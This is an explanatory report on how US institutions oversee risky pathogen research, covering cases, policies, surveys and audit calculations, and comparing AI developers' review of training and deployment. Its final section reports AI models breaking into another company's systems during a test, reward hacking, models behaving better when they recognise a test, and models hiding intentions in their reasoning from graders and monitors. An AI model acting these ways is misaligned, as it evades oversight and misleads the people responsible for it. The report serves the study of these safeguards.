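Both sides could cite the same data, depending on which parent they compared the hybrid with. It was more lethal to mice than Omicron and less lethal than the early strain. The argument for comparing it with the early strain is that most of the hybrid came from it. But by 2022 Omicron was the variant in circulation, and its spike could evade much of the immunity people had acquired. A reviewer worried about a pandemic would want to know whether the hybrid combined that ability with greater severity, and could not tell from mouse deaths alone.

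The review in Boston followed the rules. Both local bodies considered whether the laboratory could handle the virus safely, and there is no sign that it failed to. The disagreement was over whether anyone should have consulted the funder, which the university had already decided on its own was unnecessary.

A similar argument about comparisons arose over NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and the modified virus could infect human cells. Some argued that the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework should have covered the research. Others replied that the original bat virus could also infect human cells, so the research had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that neither policy applied, according to the Congressional Research Service.

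### The mpox proposal

NIAID also runs its own laboratories. In September 2022 one of its senior scientists, Bernard Moss, told the journal *Science* about plans to move genes from a more dangerous type of mpox virus into the type then spreading around the world. The more dangerous type is a select agent with a fatality rate that GAO puts at 10 percent, while the other type is rarely fatal and is not a select agent.

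Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee investigated, and the committee published an interim staff report in June 2024. The report said that NIH's own biosafety committee had approved the experiment in 2015, and accused HHS and NIH of misleading Congress for more than a year by denying the approval. The staff concluded that NIAID could not be trusted to oversee its own research on dangerous pathogens and wanted someone else to have the final say over such work.

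HHS answered that the committee was looking for a problem that did not exist, and that NIH followed strict biosafety measures. It maintained that scientists had moved genes from the milder type of the virus into the more dangerous one, but had never done the reverse. The House staff said the department had not given them documents to prove this.

The approval matters even though the report came from one side in a bitter political dispute and the proposal was never carried out, so it did no harm. A biosafety committee could approve the plan in 2015 without any dual-use rule requiring a second review, because the 2017 framework did not yet exist and mpox was not on the 2014 list. In September 2022, NIH began requiring its review entity to assess NIH scientists' proposals for enhanced pandemic pathogens.

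In this case the funder, the laboratory and the reviewers all belonged to the same agency. Moss had described the work to a committee and later to a journalist, so the outcome can't be blamed on a researcher keeping quiet.

### The 2024 policy

In May 2024 the White House science office combined the dual-use policy and the 2017 pandemic-pathogen framework into one policy with two categories. Category 1 extended dual-use review from 15 agents to every select agent. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and it went further than the 2017 framework by including experiments that weaken people's existing immunity. It also applied whatever organism the scientists started with, so reviewers would have had to consider what an experiment could produce even if the starting virus was fairly harmless.

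This would have closed some of the gaps exposed by the earlier cases. A team in Boston University's position could no longer have relied so heavily on a comparison with the more lethal parent virus, although its argument about who funded the work might still have held. All these policies depend on federal funding, and according to a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service, a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

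But the broader definition also needed more judgment. In October 2024, Gillum, Knight and Vogel brought 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers together for two days to discuss the policy. Participants supported its goals but found its language ambiguous and its key terms poorly defined. Some said they did not know how to apply it or explain it to scientists, and one feared that two institutions would interpret the same rules differently. The organisers chose participants for variety rather than at random, so the workshop doesn't show how common these complaints were, but they came from experienced people whose job was to make the policy work.

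The policy was never tested in practice. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but an executive order that month called for the government to revise or replace it, and NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in June. A replacement policy followed in July 2026.

### What biosafety professionals reported

*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) surveyed biosafety professionals in March and April 2024, while the 2014 and 2017 policies still applied. The questionnaire went to 1,096 people drawn from the membership of ABSA International and NIH's list of biosafety committee contacts, and 541 (49 percent) answered at least part of it. The researchers removed 21 people who worked outside the United States, leaving 520. Many respondents skipped questions, which the survey allowed.

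Sixty-four respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said that their workplace did research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. (One of the paper's tables gives 63.) But only three institutions had submitted such research to HHS for review.

Gillum and colleagues offer three possible reasons and do not choose between them. Respondents may have understood the definition differently from HHS, most of the work may have had no federal funding, or HHS may have missed most of the research it should have reviewed.

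The first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap. The survey question covered research that "may generate" an enhanced pathogen, while the framework covered research that an agency "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use one. A cautious biosafety officer could therefore answer yes about a project that did not need referral.

Private funding probably explains less. The paper reports that 23 of the 64 worked for "private companies", but its other figures suggest that these 23 include people at non-profit institutions such as private universities, many of which receive federal grants. Even if all 23 were outside the framework, 41 respondents would remain.

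There could be a serious problem even if few institutions had qualifying projects. If only a tenth of the 49 institutions had federally funded projects that met the HHS definition, that would be about five institutions, more than the three that submitted any. Someone would have to read the protocols to find out how many institutions had such projects.

Of the respondents who gave an answer, about one in eight chose "I do not know" when asked whether their workplace did research that could produce an enhanced pathogen. The share was the same for research covered by the dual-use policy. Most respondents had biosafety duties, so the uncertainty among other staff is probably greater.

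Institutions with more biosafety staff were more likely to report high-risk work. Of respondents at institutions with one biosafety or biosecurity specialist, 14 percent said their institution did research covered by the dual-use policy, compared with 56 percent at institutions with five or more. For enhanced pathogens, the figures were 4 and 32 percent. Institutions that do dangerous research probably hire more staff to oversee it. But a larger team may also notice dangerous research that a single officer would miss, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

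About half of academic respondents (93 of 180) said that their workplace reviewed experiments for dual-use risk even when the policy did not require it. Among for-profit institutions, the share was 27 percent (12 of 44). Committees can therefore review experiments that are not on the official list, but whether they do may depend on the institution.

Respondents were unenthusiastic about both policies, rating the dual-use policy 2.80 and the pandemic-pathogen policy 2.65 for reducing risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Academic respondents rated financial support for overseeing these policies at 2.13 and 1.83, compared with 2.87 for the Select Agent Program, which has the force of law. People who thought their institution had a good system for reporting violations also tended to think the federal policies worked. Gillum and colleagues suggest that a good reporting system may inspire confidence, but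 acknowledge that some people may be more optimistic about everything.

### What the scientists themselves said

The researchers who do the experiments have to recognise a risk before any local reviewer can assess it. In January and February 2022, Greene and colleagues surveyed researchers at one prestigious American university to find out whether they do. They contacted 347 people whose departments did life-science research and received 183 responses. They excluded 56 because the respondents had answered too fast or failed attention checks, and analysed the remaining 127. All the participants worked in laboratories that directly manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses.

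To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Thirty-five answered questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about deliberate misuse of biological materials and 33 about the release of dangerous information. The other 22 answered a separate set of questions about information risks. Participants in the first three groups said how often they considered their group's risk in their own laboratory's work, and how often a typical scientist in their field should. The table shows how many met or exceeded the standard they set for others.

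| Risk | Faculty | Students, postdocs and staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Release of dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Only 17 of 84 people met their own standard. Non-faculty most often answered that they never, or almost never, considered misuse or information release. But 82 percent of those asked about misuse, and 93 percent of those asked about information release, agreed at least slightly that considering the risk was unofficially their responsibility, so a lack of conscience doesn't seem to be the reason.

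Training may explain part of the difference. Seventy percent of participants had received formal instruction about laboratory accidents, but only 13 percent had received it about misuse and 7 percent about information release. Most said that their laboratory meetings never or almost never covered misuse or information release. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought that those pressures discouraged it.

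These results need caution because only 27 faculty members took part and the rows in the table cover very few people. Faculty usually lead the projects and would make the first classification under the 2014 policy, and they did noticeably better than their juniors. Nearly all participants worked at BSL-2+ or lower, and 71 of 91 said that their laboratory could do little or no harm even if people were careless, so many of them may have been right to spend little time on misuse.

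Greene and colleagues point out that a low containment level does not rule out dual-use risk. Experts have seen some potential for misuse in gene drives, studies of how the immune system regulates itself, and computer models of how viruses work. A scientist who works with harmless organisms and has had no training on the risks of misuse has little reason to suspect that a result might be dangerous.

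### How much depends on the first classification

Review under the 2014 policy depends heavily on what the researcher reports. The review entity can overrule a researcher who thinks a project is harmless, but only if it hears about it. The surveys suggest that many researchers are poorly prepared for this reporting and that some biosafety staff don't know enough about the work to correct them.

However, the failures of review in these three cases went beyond a scientist misclassifying an experiment. Nobody had to classify the H5N1 experiments before they were done. Boston University itself defended the decision not to consult the funder. At NIAID, a committee approved the mpox proposal.

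The 2017 framework is also evidence that researchers are not solely to blame. It gave the job of flagging projects to the funding agency. The agency has more expertise than most universities and reads every proposal, yet only four projects reached departmental review. It still depended on what researchers wrote in their proposals, but it also wanted the research it funded to go ahead and had to apply a vague definition. Moving the first decision away from the researcher does not help much if whoever makes it instead has similar interests and the same unclear rule.

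Successive policies also replaced one weakness with another. A list of agents is easy to apply and check, but it leaves out dangerous work with any agent not on it. A definition based on possible results can cover that work, but someone has to predict the results, and the people best able to do so are usually the ones who want to run the experiment.

Greene and colleagues suggest screening far more projects, but much more quickly. Every researcher would answer a short checklist, like the Netherlands Biosecurity Office's "Dual-Use Quickscan", and most projects would pass easily. The checklist would at least make researchers consider misuse before they started. It would still rely on their answers, so an institution would need to check some of them.

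It could do so by taking a random sample of projects that researchers had marked as harmless and giving them to several outside reviewers who didn't know the original answers. If the reviewers agreed that some projects needed review, the researchers had missed them, and training or independent screening should help. If the reviewers disagreed, the definition would be at fault. Greene and colleagues mention a forthcoming study in which experts differed widely over how much synthetic biology research has dual-use potential, so the definition may well be the harder problem to fix.

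## Who checks the committees

Auditing projects that researchers have marked as harmless requires the authority to open the project files. For most of the fifty years since 1976, nobody outside an institution routinely did such audits. NIH could punish an institution whose committee had failed, but it usually learned of the failure from the institution or from a critic. In the summer of 2026, the federal government issued one policy and proposed another, both of which would give outsiders more to check.

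### How NIH learns that a committee has failed

If an institution breaks the Guidelines, NIH can demand changes, require NIH approval for the institution's projects, or withdraw funding for its recombinant research. NIH can use these powers only if it knows that something is wrong. Institutions must report violations and accidents to NIH, and each year they send it an updated list of their committee members.

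A membership list does not show whether a committee meets, and Mount Sinai's, for example, did not. The requirement to report problems is also least effective where NIH most needs it, because a committee that reviews nothing will notice few violations, and the institution itself decides which problems are significant.

Regular audits could check the committees' work, but Jessica Tucker of NIH's Office of Science Policy told Undark that the agency does not audit committees. When NIH has stepped in, it has mostly asked for corrections. It made Virginia Tech's committee re-evaluate the research on its campus, and it answered the complaints that Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project made in 2004 with guidance, a reminder and a promise of site visits. No university was reported to have lost its funding in either case.

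The size of the penalty may be part of the reason, since cutting off grants would also stop the work of many careful researchers. A milder option is for NIH to approve the institution's projects itself, but that would add to NIH's workload.

### Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria, then caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock that can give people long-lasting fevers. The bacterium was on the federal list of select agents, so the university had to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) immediately. It did not do so until April 2007, after Hammond had requested its records under the Texas public information law. More records showed that three other workers had tested positive in 2006 for exposure to another listed agent, the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the university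 had not reported those results either.

On June 30, 2007, the CDC suspended all work with listed agents at Texas A&M. Its investigators found further violations, including people who had worked with the agents without authorisation. In early 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. A large research university could afford this, and losing months of research probably did it more harm.

The CDC acted firmly once it knew, and it could do so without cutting off its own grants. But a campaigner, not a federal inspector, exposed the infections, and he relied on a law that gives access to the internal records of public universities but not private ones. The university had not reported the infections despite strong penalties for failing to do so, perhaps because it thought nobody would find out.

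### Reviewers outside the institution

Some places do not leave the decision to the institution and its funder. The table compares four of these arrangements with NIH's.

| Reviewer | Work it covers | Does it matter who pays? | Main power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | Recombinant research at institutions with NIH support for such research | Yes | Withdraw funding |
| Boston Public Health Commission | BSL-3 and BSL-4 research in the city | No | Refuse approval |
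| Cambridge's city biosafety committee | Recombinant DNA research in the city | No | Refuse or withdraw a permit |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Listed pathogens and toxins | No | Suspend or revoke a registration; fines |
| Australia's Gene Technology Regulator | Genetically modified organisms | No | Refuse, suspend or cancel a licence; prosecution |

Boston is the best place to see what a second reviewer adds, because a city commission and a university committee both review the same protocol. Only fragments of the record are public. The commission asked for one small addition to a Boston University protocol in 2020, and it approved the work on the hybrid coronavirus that caused the 2022 dispute. Like the university committee, it reviewed that work for containment, so its approval did little to settle whether anyone should have consulted the funder first. A second reviewer is most useful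 if it asks a question the first did not, or has less to lose by refusing.

Cambridge passed its ordinance in 1977, after heated hearings over Harvard's laboratory. Its clearest effect has been on openness, since the two large biotechnology companies that gave Hammond their minutes were both based there. The city also became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so compulsory local oversight evidently did not drive the industry away. To judge whether the two cities' reviews made research safer, we would need to know how many projects each has refused or changed, but there seems to be no published count.

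Congress gave the Select Agent Program its present legal form in 2002, in a bioterrorism law passed after the anthrax letters of 2001. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run it together. They inspect laboratories and must approve certain experiments in advance, such as giving a listed agent resistance to a useful drug. The programme's short record of suspended registrations and prevented experiments is better evidence of action than anything NIH has published about its own enforcement. However, it covers only a short list of agents, and a registered laboratory at Texas A&M concealed an infection for more than a year.

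Australia has kept local committees but placed them under a national regulator. The Gene Technology Act 2000, which came into force in 2001, sorts work by risk. An institution's biosafety committee can clear a class of low-risk contained work itself, and the institution reports that work to the regulator every year. Riskier contained work needs a licence. The local committee checks the application before it goes to the regulator, which normally has 90 working days to decide. The regulator can send inspectors, and working without a required licence is a criminal offence. These duties come from legislation rather than a grant, so a private company has the same ones as a university.

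This arrangement removes the funder's conflict of interest and covers privately funded work, which addresses two of the main complaints about the American system. But the Act, like the Guidelines, regulates a technique. It applies to genetically modified organisms, and Australia handles dangerous unmodified pathogens under other rules. The regulator publishes reports on its inspections and the breaches it finds, but a low number of breaches could mean either that laboratories are careful or that inspectors miss some. Comparing accident rates with the United States would not settle this either, because the two countries require reports of different events.

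### The federal policy of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20, 2026. The policy replaces the dual-use policies of 2012 to 2024 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work with a biological agent that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or escape immunity, and changing which hosts it can infect. An agency may still fund a project after review if it could only *potentially* lead to one of these outcomes.

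Suppose a university laboratory applies for a federal grant to adapt a new coronavirus to mice. The principal investigator must first decide whether the project meets either definition and sign a statement, which is called a negative attestation if the answer is no. A university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate, and the university attests that the investigator answered correctly.

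Adapting a virus to mice changes its host range, so whether the experiment needs further review depends on whether it could have serious consequences for society. If the investigator thinks it might, she and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before they submit the proposal. If the agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the review entity then write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, including changes to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Both go to a single federal body, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The agency then decides whether to fund the project. In an emergency, or for national security, agency heads can ask for an expedited review within 30 days.

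Once the project has funding, the review entity must check at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan. If the work turns out at any stage to be possibly dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the university, the review entity and the agency within 24 hours. An investigator who fails to recognise and report it can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the institution too.

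A less visible clause that could matter as much requires institutions to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets people with inside knowledge sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep a share of what it recovers. A technician who knows that a negative attestation is false would therefore have a financial reason to come forward, and the government would not have to rely only on its own inspectors.

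The local review entity needs at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflicts of interest with the research they review, though the policy does not define a conflict of interest. NIH reserves two seats on a biosafety committee for outsiders, but the United States Government only encourages institutions to include local residents in the review entity, so all five members could be the investigator's colleagues. The entity also writes the risk assessment with the investigator, which should make the assessment better informed but means that the local reviewers judge a document they helped write.

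The federal body will be the system's first reviewer with no stake in the institution. Its members will include experts in microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report every year on its recommendations. The HHS group that reviewed pandemic-pathogen research under the 2017 framework never made its members' qualifications public. But the agencies that fund the research will set up the new body, and it will include government officials, so it is more clearly independent of the universities than of the funders. The policy also leaves open whether an agency may fund a project against the body's advice.

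The policy still covers privately funded research only partly. An institution that receives federal life-science money must identify risky projects that it funds from other sources and report them to its main federal funder once a year. Boston University would have had to report a self-funded experiment of this kind, although the annual report could arrive after the experiment was over. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous work everywhere would take new legislation.

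### What an audit of negative attestations would find

The federal body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers sign 194 negative attestations in a year and 4 of them are wrong. The body could audit at most 48. If auditors recognised the error in every wrong attestation they opened, they would catch about one of the 4 on average.

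Each wrong attestation has a 48 in 194 chance of an audit. On average, the body will find 4 × 48/194 = 0.99 of them, or about one. It leaves 146 attestations unopened, and the chance that all four wrong ones are among them is

146/194 × 145/193 × 144/192 × 143/191 ≈ 0.32.

So the body has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one error. Its chance of finding all four is 48/194 × 47/193 × 46/192 × 45/191, or about 1 in 300.

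An audit of this size will therefore miss most of the wrongly classified projects. It is more useful for estimating how common they are. One error among 48 projects would suggest about four among 194. The true number could easily be lower or higher, but the body would have good reason to examine the rest. Auditors could find more errors by choosing projects that look risky, but they could not estimate the overall error rate from that sample.

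The threat of an audit should deter deliberate lies, because a one-in-four chance of discovery, followed by up to five years without federal money, is a bad risk for anyone who runs a laboratory. The threat does much less to prevent honest misjudgement, since a researcher who thinks a project is harmless has no reason to fear an audit.

The 68 percent chance of finding at least one wrong attestation rests on the generous assumption that auditors always recognise an error. If they recognised only half of the wrong attestations they opened, the chance would fall to about 41 percent. Experts have disagreed about what counts as dual-use research, and an auditor and a researcher could read the same protocol and definition and reach different answers.

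It is also unclear which attestations the auditors will receive. The policy tells agencies to give the federal body all positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF research or IROC proposals" (DGOF is dangerous gain-of-function, and IROC is international research of concern). If this covers only proposals that somebody has already identified as risky, the auditors will never see the projects that everyone overlooked. Audits are also optional, so an understaffed body could check 2 percent of the attestations or none.

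### Objections to the July policy

Supporters and critics disagree most about the policy's wording. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague language could complicate the rules.

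The text gives them some reason to worry. "Substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that needs review, is not defined. Serious consequences for society can include harm to recreation. One passage requires a review entity only at institutions whose federally funded work could be dangerous, but another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science money. A small college with one grant for harmless work therefore can't be sure whether it needs one. Agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for allowing such research.

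The policy does improve on the 2017 framework in one respect. It defines "potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, and it excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Experts can still disagree about what is trivial, but the definition makes clear that the standard does not require certainty.

RAND's September 2026 working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, recommends that agencies adopt a transparent procedure with objective criteria for dangerous research. These criteria would make attestations easier to audit, since the auditor and the researcher would at least be answering the same questions. They could also bring back the main weakness of the old lists, which missed any danger their writers had not foreseen. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the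 campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson welcomes the grey areas for this reason. He argues that lists can never cover everything the life sciences will produce, so reviewers still need to think about individual cases.

Both arguments have some force, and agencies could combine the two approaches by publishing criteria with worked examples for common kinds of experiment and leaving unusual ones to the federal body.

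Other critics think the policy stops too much research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy says that it does not prohibit essential medical products or countermeasures, and reviewers must weigh the possible contribution to them. But a researcher may not know until an experiment is done whether it will help to make a vaccine. Because the penalty for a mistake is a five-year ban, some researchers will probably avoid useful work near the boundary of what is allowed. It is very hard to measure whether this loss outweighs the harm from the accidents the policy prevents, because nobody can count the discoveries or outbreaks that did not happen.

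### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH published its own proposal on August 19, 2026, after six regional listening sessions and more than 200 comments. The proposal would replace the NIH Guidelines and covers containment, which biosafety committees have traditionally overseen.

The NIH draft would cover laboratory research with any biohazard that poses a known or potential risk to human health, including unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease). Its definition of genetic modification includes stable changes that scientists produce by passing a virus from one animal to the next, so a virus adapted to mice this way would need review, just like an engineered one. The rules would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding, whatever the funding is for.

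The draft would remove genetically modified plants and deliberate releases outside the laboratory from the system, so an experiment like Gary Strobel's on the Montana elms would fall to other agencies, even if the bacterium was recombinant. The draft's list of research that needs NIH approval also omits the transfer of drug resistance to microbes, which currently needs the NIH Director's approval when it could make a disease harder to control. The July policy covers such experiments, so agencies may regard the second check as unnecessary.

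Under the draft policy, an institution would have to give NIH a written assurance that it complies with the policy before doing any covered research. NIH would approve the assurance for up to four years and could restrict or withdraw its approval. According to NIH, the assurance would replace the current registration and yearly updates. NIH could then refuse to let an institution start, which it might do more readily than cancel grants already in use. But it would base its approval largely on documents the institution wrote. The draft's list of NIH's duties doesn't include auditing or inspecting committees.

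The draft relies more on the public. Institutions would have to post every incident report on their websites, even reports of minor accidents that they need not send to NIH. At present people have to request such reports under the Freedom of Information Act. For reportable incidents, institutions would have to post NIH's final response too. They would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they knew of them, and send a full report within 30 days. However, they would not have to publish the report until 30 days after NIH's final response, so a slow response would delay publication. Posting would not have exposed the infection at Texas A&M either, unless the university had chosen to report it.

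To encourage institutions to be candid about their mistakes, NIH proposes a national centre that would take their confidential reports of near-misses and procedural problems. NIH would not use these reports in enforcement or funding decisions unless the incident had infected a laboratory worker or released something into the environment. This protects the reports that other laboratories could learn most from.

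The wider scope would give committees more to review, and many are already short of staff. To compensate, the draft would let one or a few members approve lower-risk work, such as research with unmodified Risk Group 2 agents, well-characterised cell lines and minor amendments. These members could refer difficult cases to the full committee and would have to report each approval at its next meeting. This may save less work than it seems, because some experiments with modified harmless microbes can now start as soon as the investigator notifies the committee, but could need approval first under the draft. It is unclear whether they would, because the draft lists "RG1 biological agents" in this category but defines a biological agent as something that causes human disease, which Risk Group 1 organisms by definition do not.

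The draft could also make decisions more consistent. The first committee that wanted to lower containment for a particular kind of work with a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent would need NIH's approval. NIH would publish its decision, and other committees could then use it. Two universities working with the same weakened virus would at least start from the same NIH decision.

### Where both policies stood in December 2026

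Neither redesign appeared to be in effect by December 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, describes the NIH draft as still under consideration after the comment period closed on October 19. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so even if NIH had published it in December, committees would have kept working under the old Guidelines until June 2027.

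The July policy is in force as a statement of what the government will not fund, but most of its procedures depend on later steps. The funding agencies had until October 18 to set up the federal review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, although another passage gives them 180 days for the guidance. Institutions have until January 16, 2027, to set up their review entities. Harvard Medical School lists no NIH guidance and advises institutions to keep watching for it. Its latest entry is dated November 16, so it might be missing guidance that NIH issued on the day of the deadline.

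In the meantime, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every project that it had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The July policy has already replaced the older dual-use rules, but the new reviews have not visibly started. Unless agencies and institutions keep applying the old rules, some unflagged projects may have less dual-use oversight than they had before the government decided to tighten it.

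## How AI developers approve training runs and deployment

AI developers review their own models under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The original policy defined capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that would require Anthropic to have stronger safeguards.

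A developer can stop at four points: before training a model, during training, before its own staff use the model for real work (internal deployment), and before releasing it to customers. Most early policies centred on release, which made sense while the main worry was what customers might do with a model. But in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The models included one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late for that model.

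### Who assesses and who decides

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in an area such as cyberattacks, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model still in development reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards for the development work, whether or not it plans a release.

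OpenAI prepares one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can then accept or reject the recommendation, as federal agencies could when the health department advised them on enhanced pathogens.

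When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, one or more of the company's councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, must review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of 2025 documents.

The table sets these procedures beside two from 2026 that the rest of this section describes.

| Policy | What triggers review | Who assesses or decides | Who oversees them |
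| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | A model reaches High or Critical | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; OpenAI's leadership decides | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines (September 2026) | A frontier reinforcement learning run | A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto | The same committee, which can read the safety case |
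| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) | A Risk Report falls due | Anthropic writes the report; outside reviewers may examine it | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review |
| Google DeepMind's policy (2025) | A model reaches an alert threshold | One or more company councils approve a response plan | The rule names no higher body |

Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. Developers typically plan to test models during training and both before and after deployment.

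The developer still decides what counts as "sufficient". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for not specifying how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. A biosafety committee also relies on judgment, but it starts from NIH's description of what a BSL-3 laboratory must contain.

It is also unclear who now does some of the assessment at OpenAI. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group still existed in November, but the quality of its recommendations depends on the quality of the reports it receives.

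### From release to training

OpenAI has published the most about review during training, in several documents that overlap.

| OpenAI document | Before training | During training | Before internal deployment | Before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | No | Only at Critical | Partly; it considers the risk of misaligned models | Yes, from High |
| *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | No | No | For some risks | Yes |
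| Safety-case guidelines (September 2026) | Reinforcement learning only | Reinforcement learning only | No | No |
| Stage-by-stage reviews (November 2026) | No | Tests, but no fixed review | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets new legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

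That foundation was already due for replacement by August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework* to unify the company's safeguards across training and deployment. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the framework commits the company to pausing development at that threshold. The framework's wording is weaker. It requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI must pause only if they aren't ready.

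OpenAI had apparently not published the revised framework by December 2026. It had instead published guidelines for one kind of training and a description of how it handles each stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, the company said that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. But it also said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, whereas a biosafety committee must review a Section III-D experiment.

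This leaves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, with little formal review. That could change under a newer proposal from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman. Around the start of December, they suggested that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which developers can track during pretraining.

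OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces many of those improvements, so a company could stay below a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### OpenAI's safety case for a training run

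*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it, and counted training as part of development.

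On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The fullest account of what the documentation should contain is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation has to cover three technical subjects.

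Training should not teach a model bad behaviour such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to check the training data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may then behave better than usual. They should set thresholds at which this recognition blocks a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. A model that earned points for harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.

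Containment is the part closest to biosafety. The model works inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and the developer has to secure both the sandbox and the systems that host it. OpenAI wants developers to test these barriers by attacking them with partly trained versions of the model, and to keep unalterable records of what the model did.

The third subject is monitoring, which should catch as much known misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Each high-priority alert should have a deadline, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.

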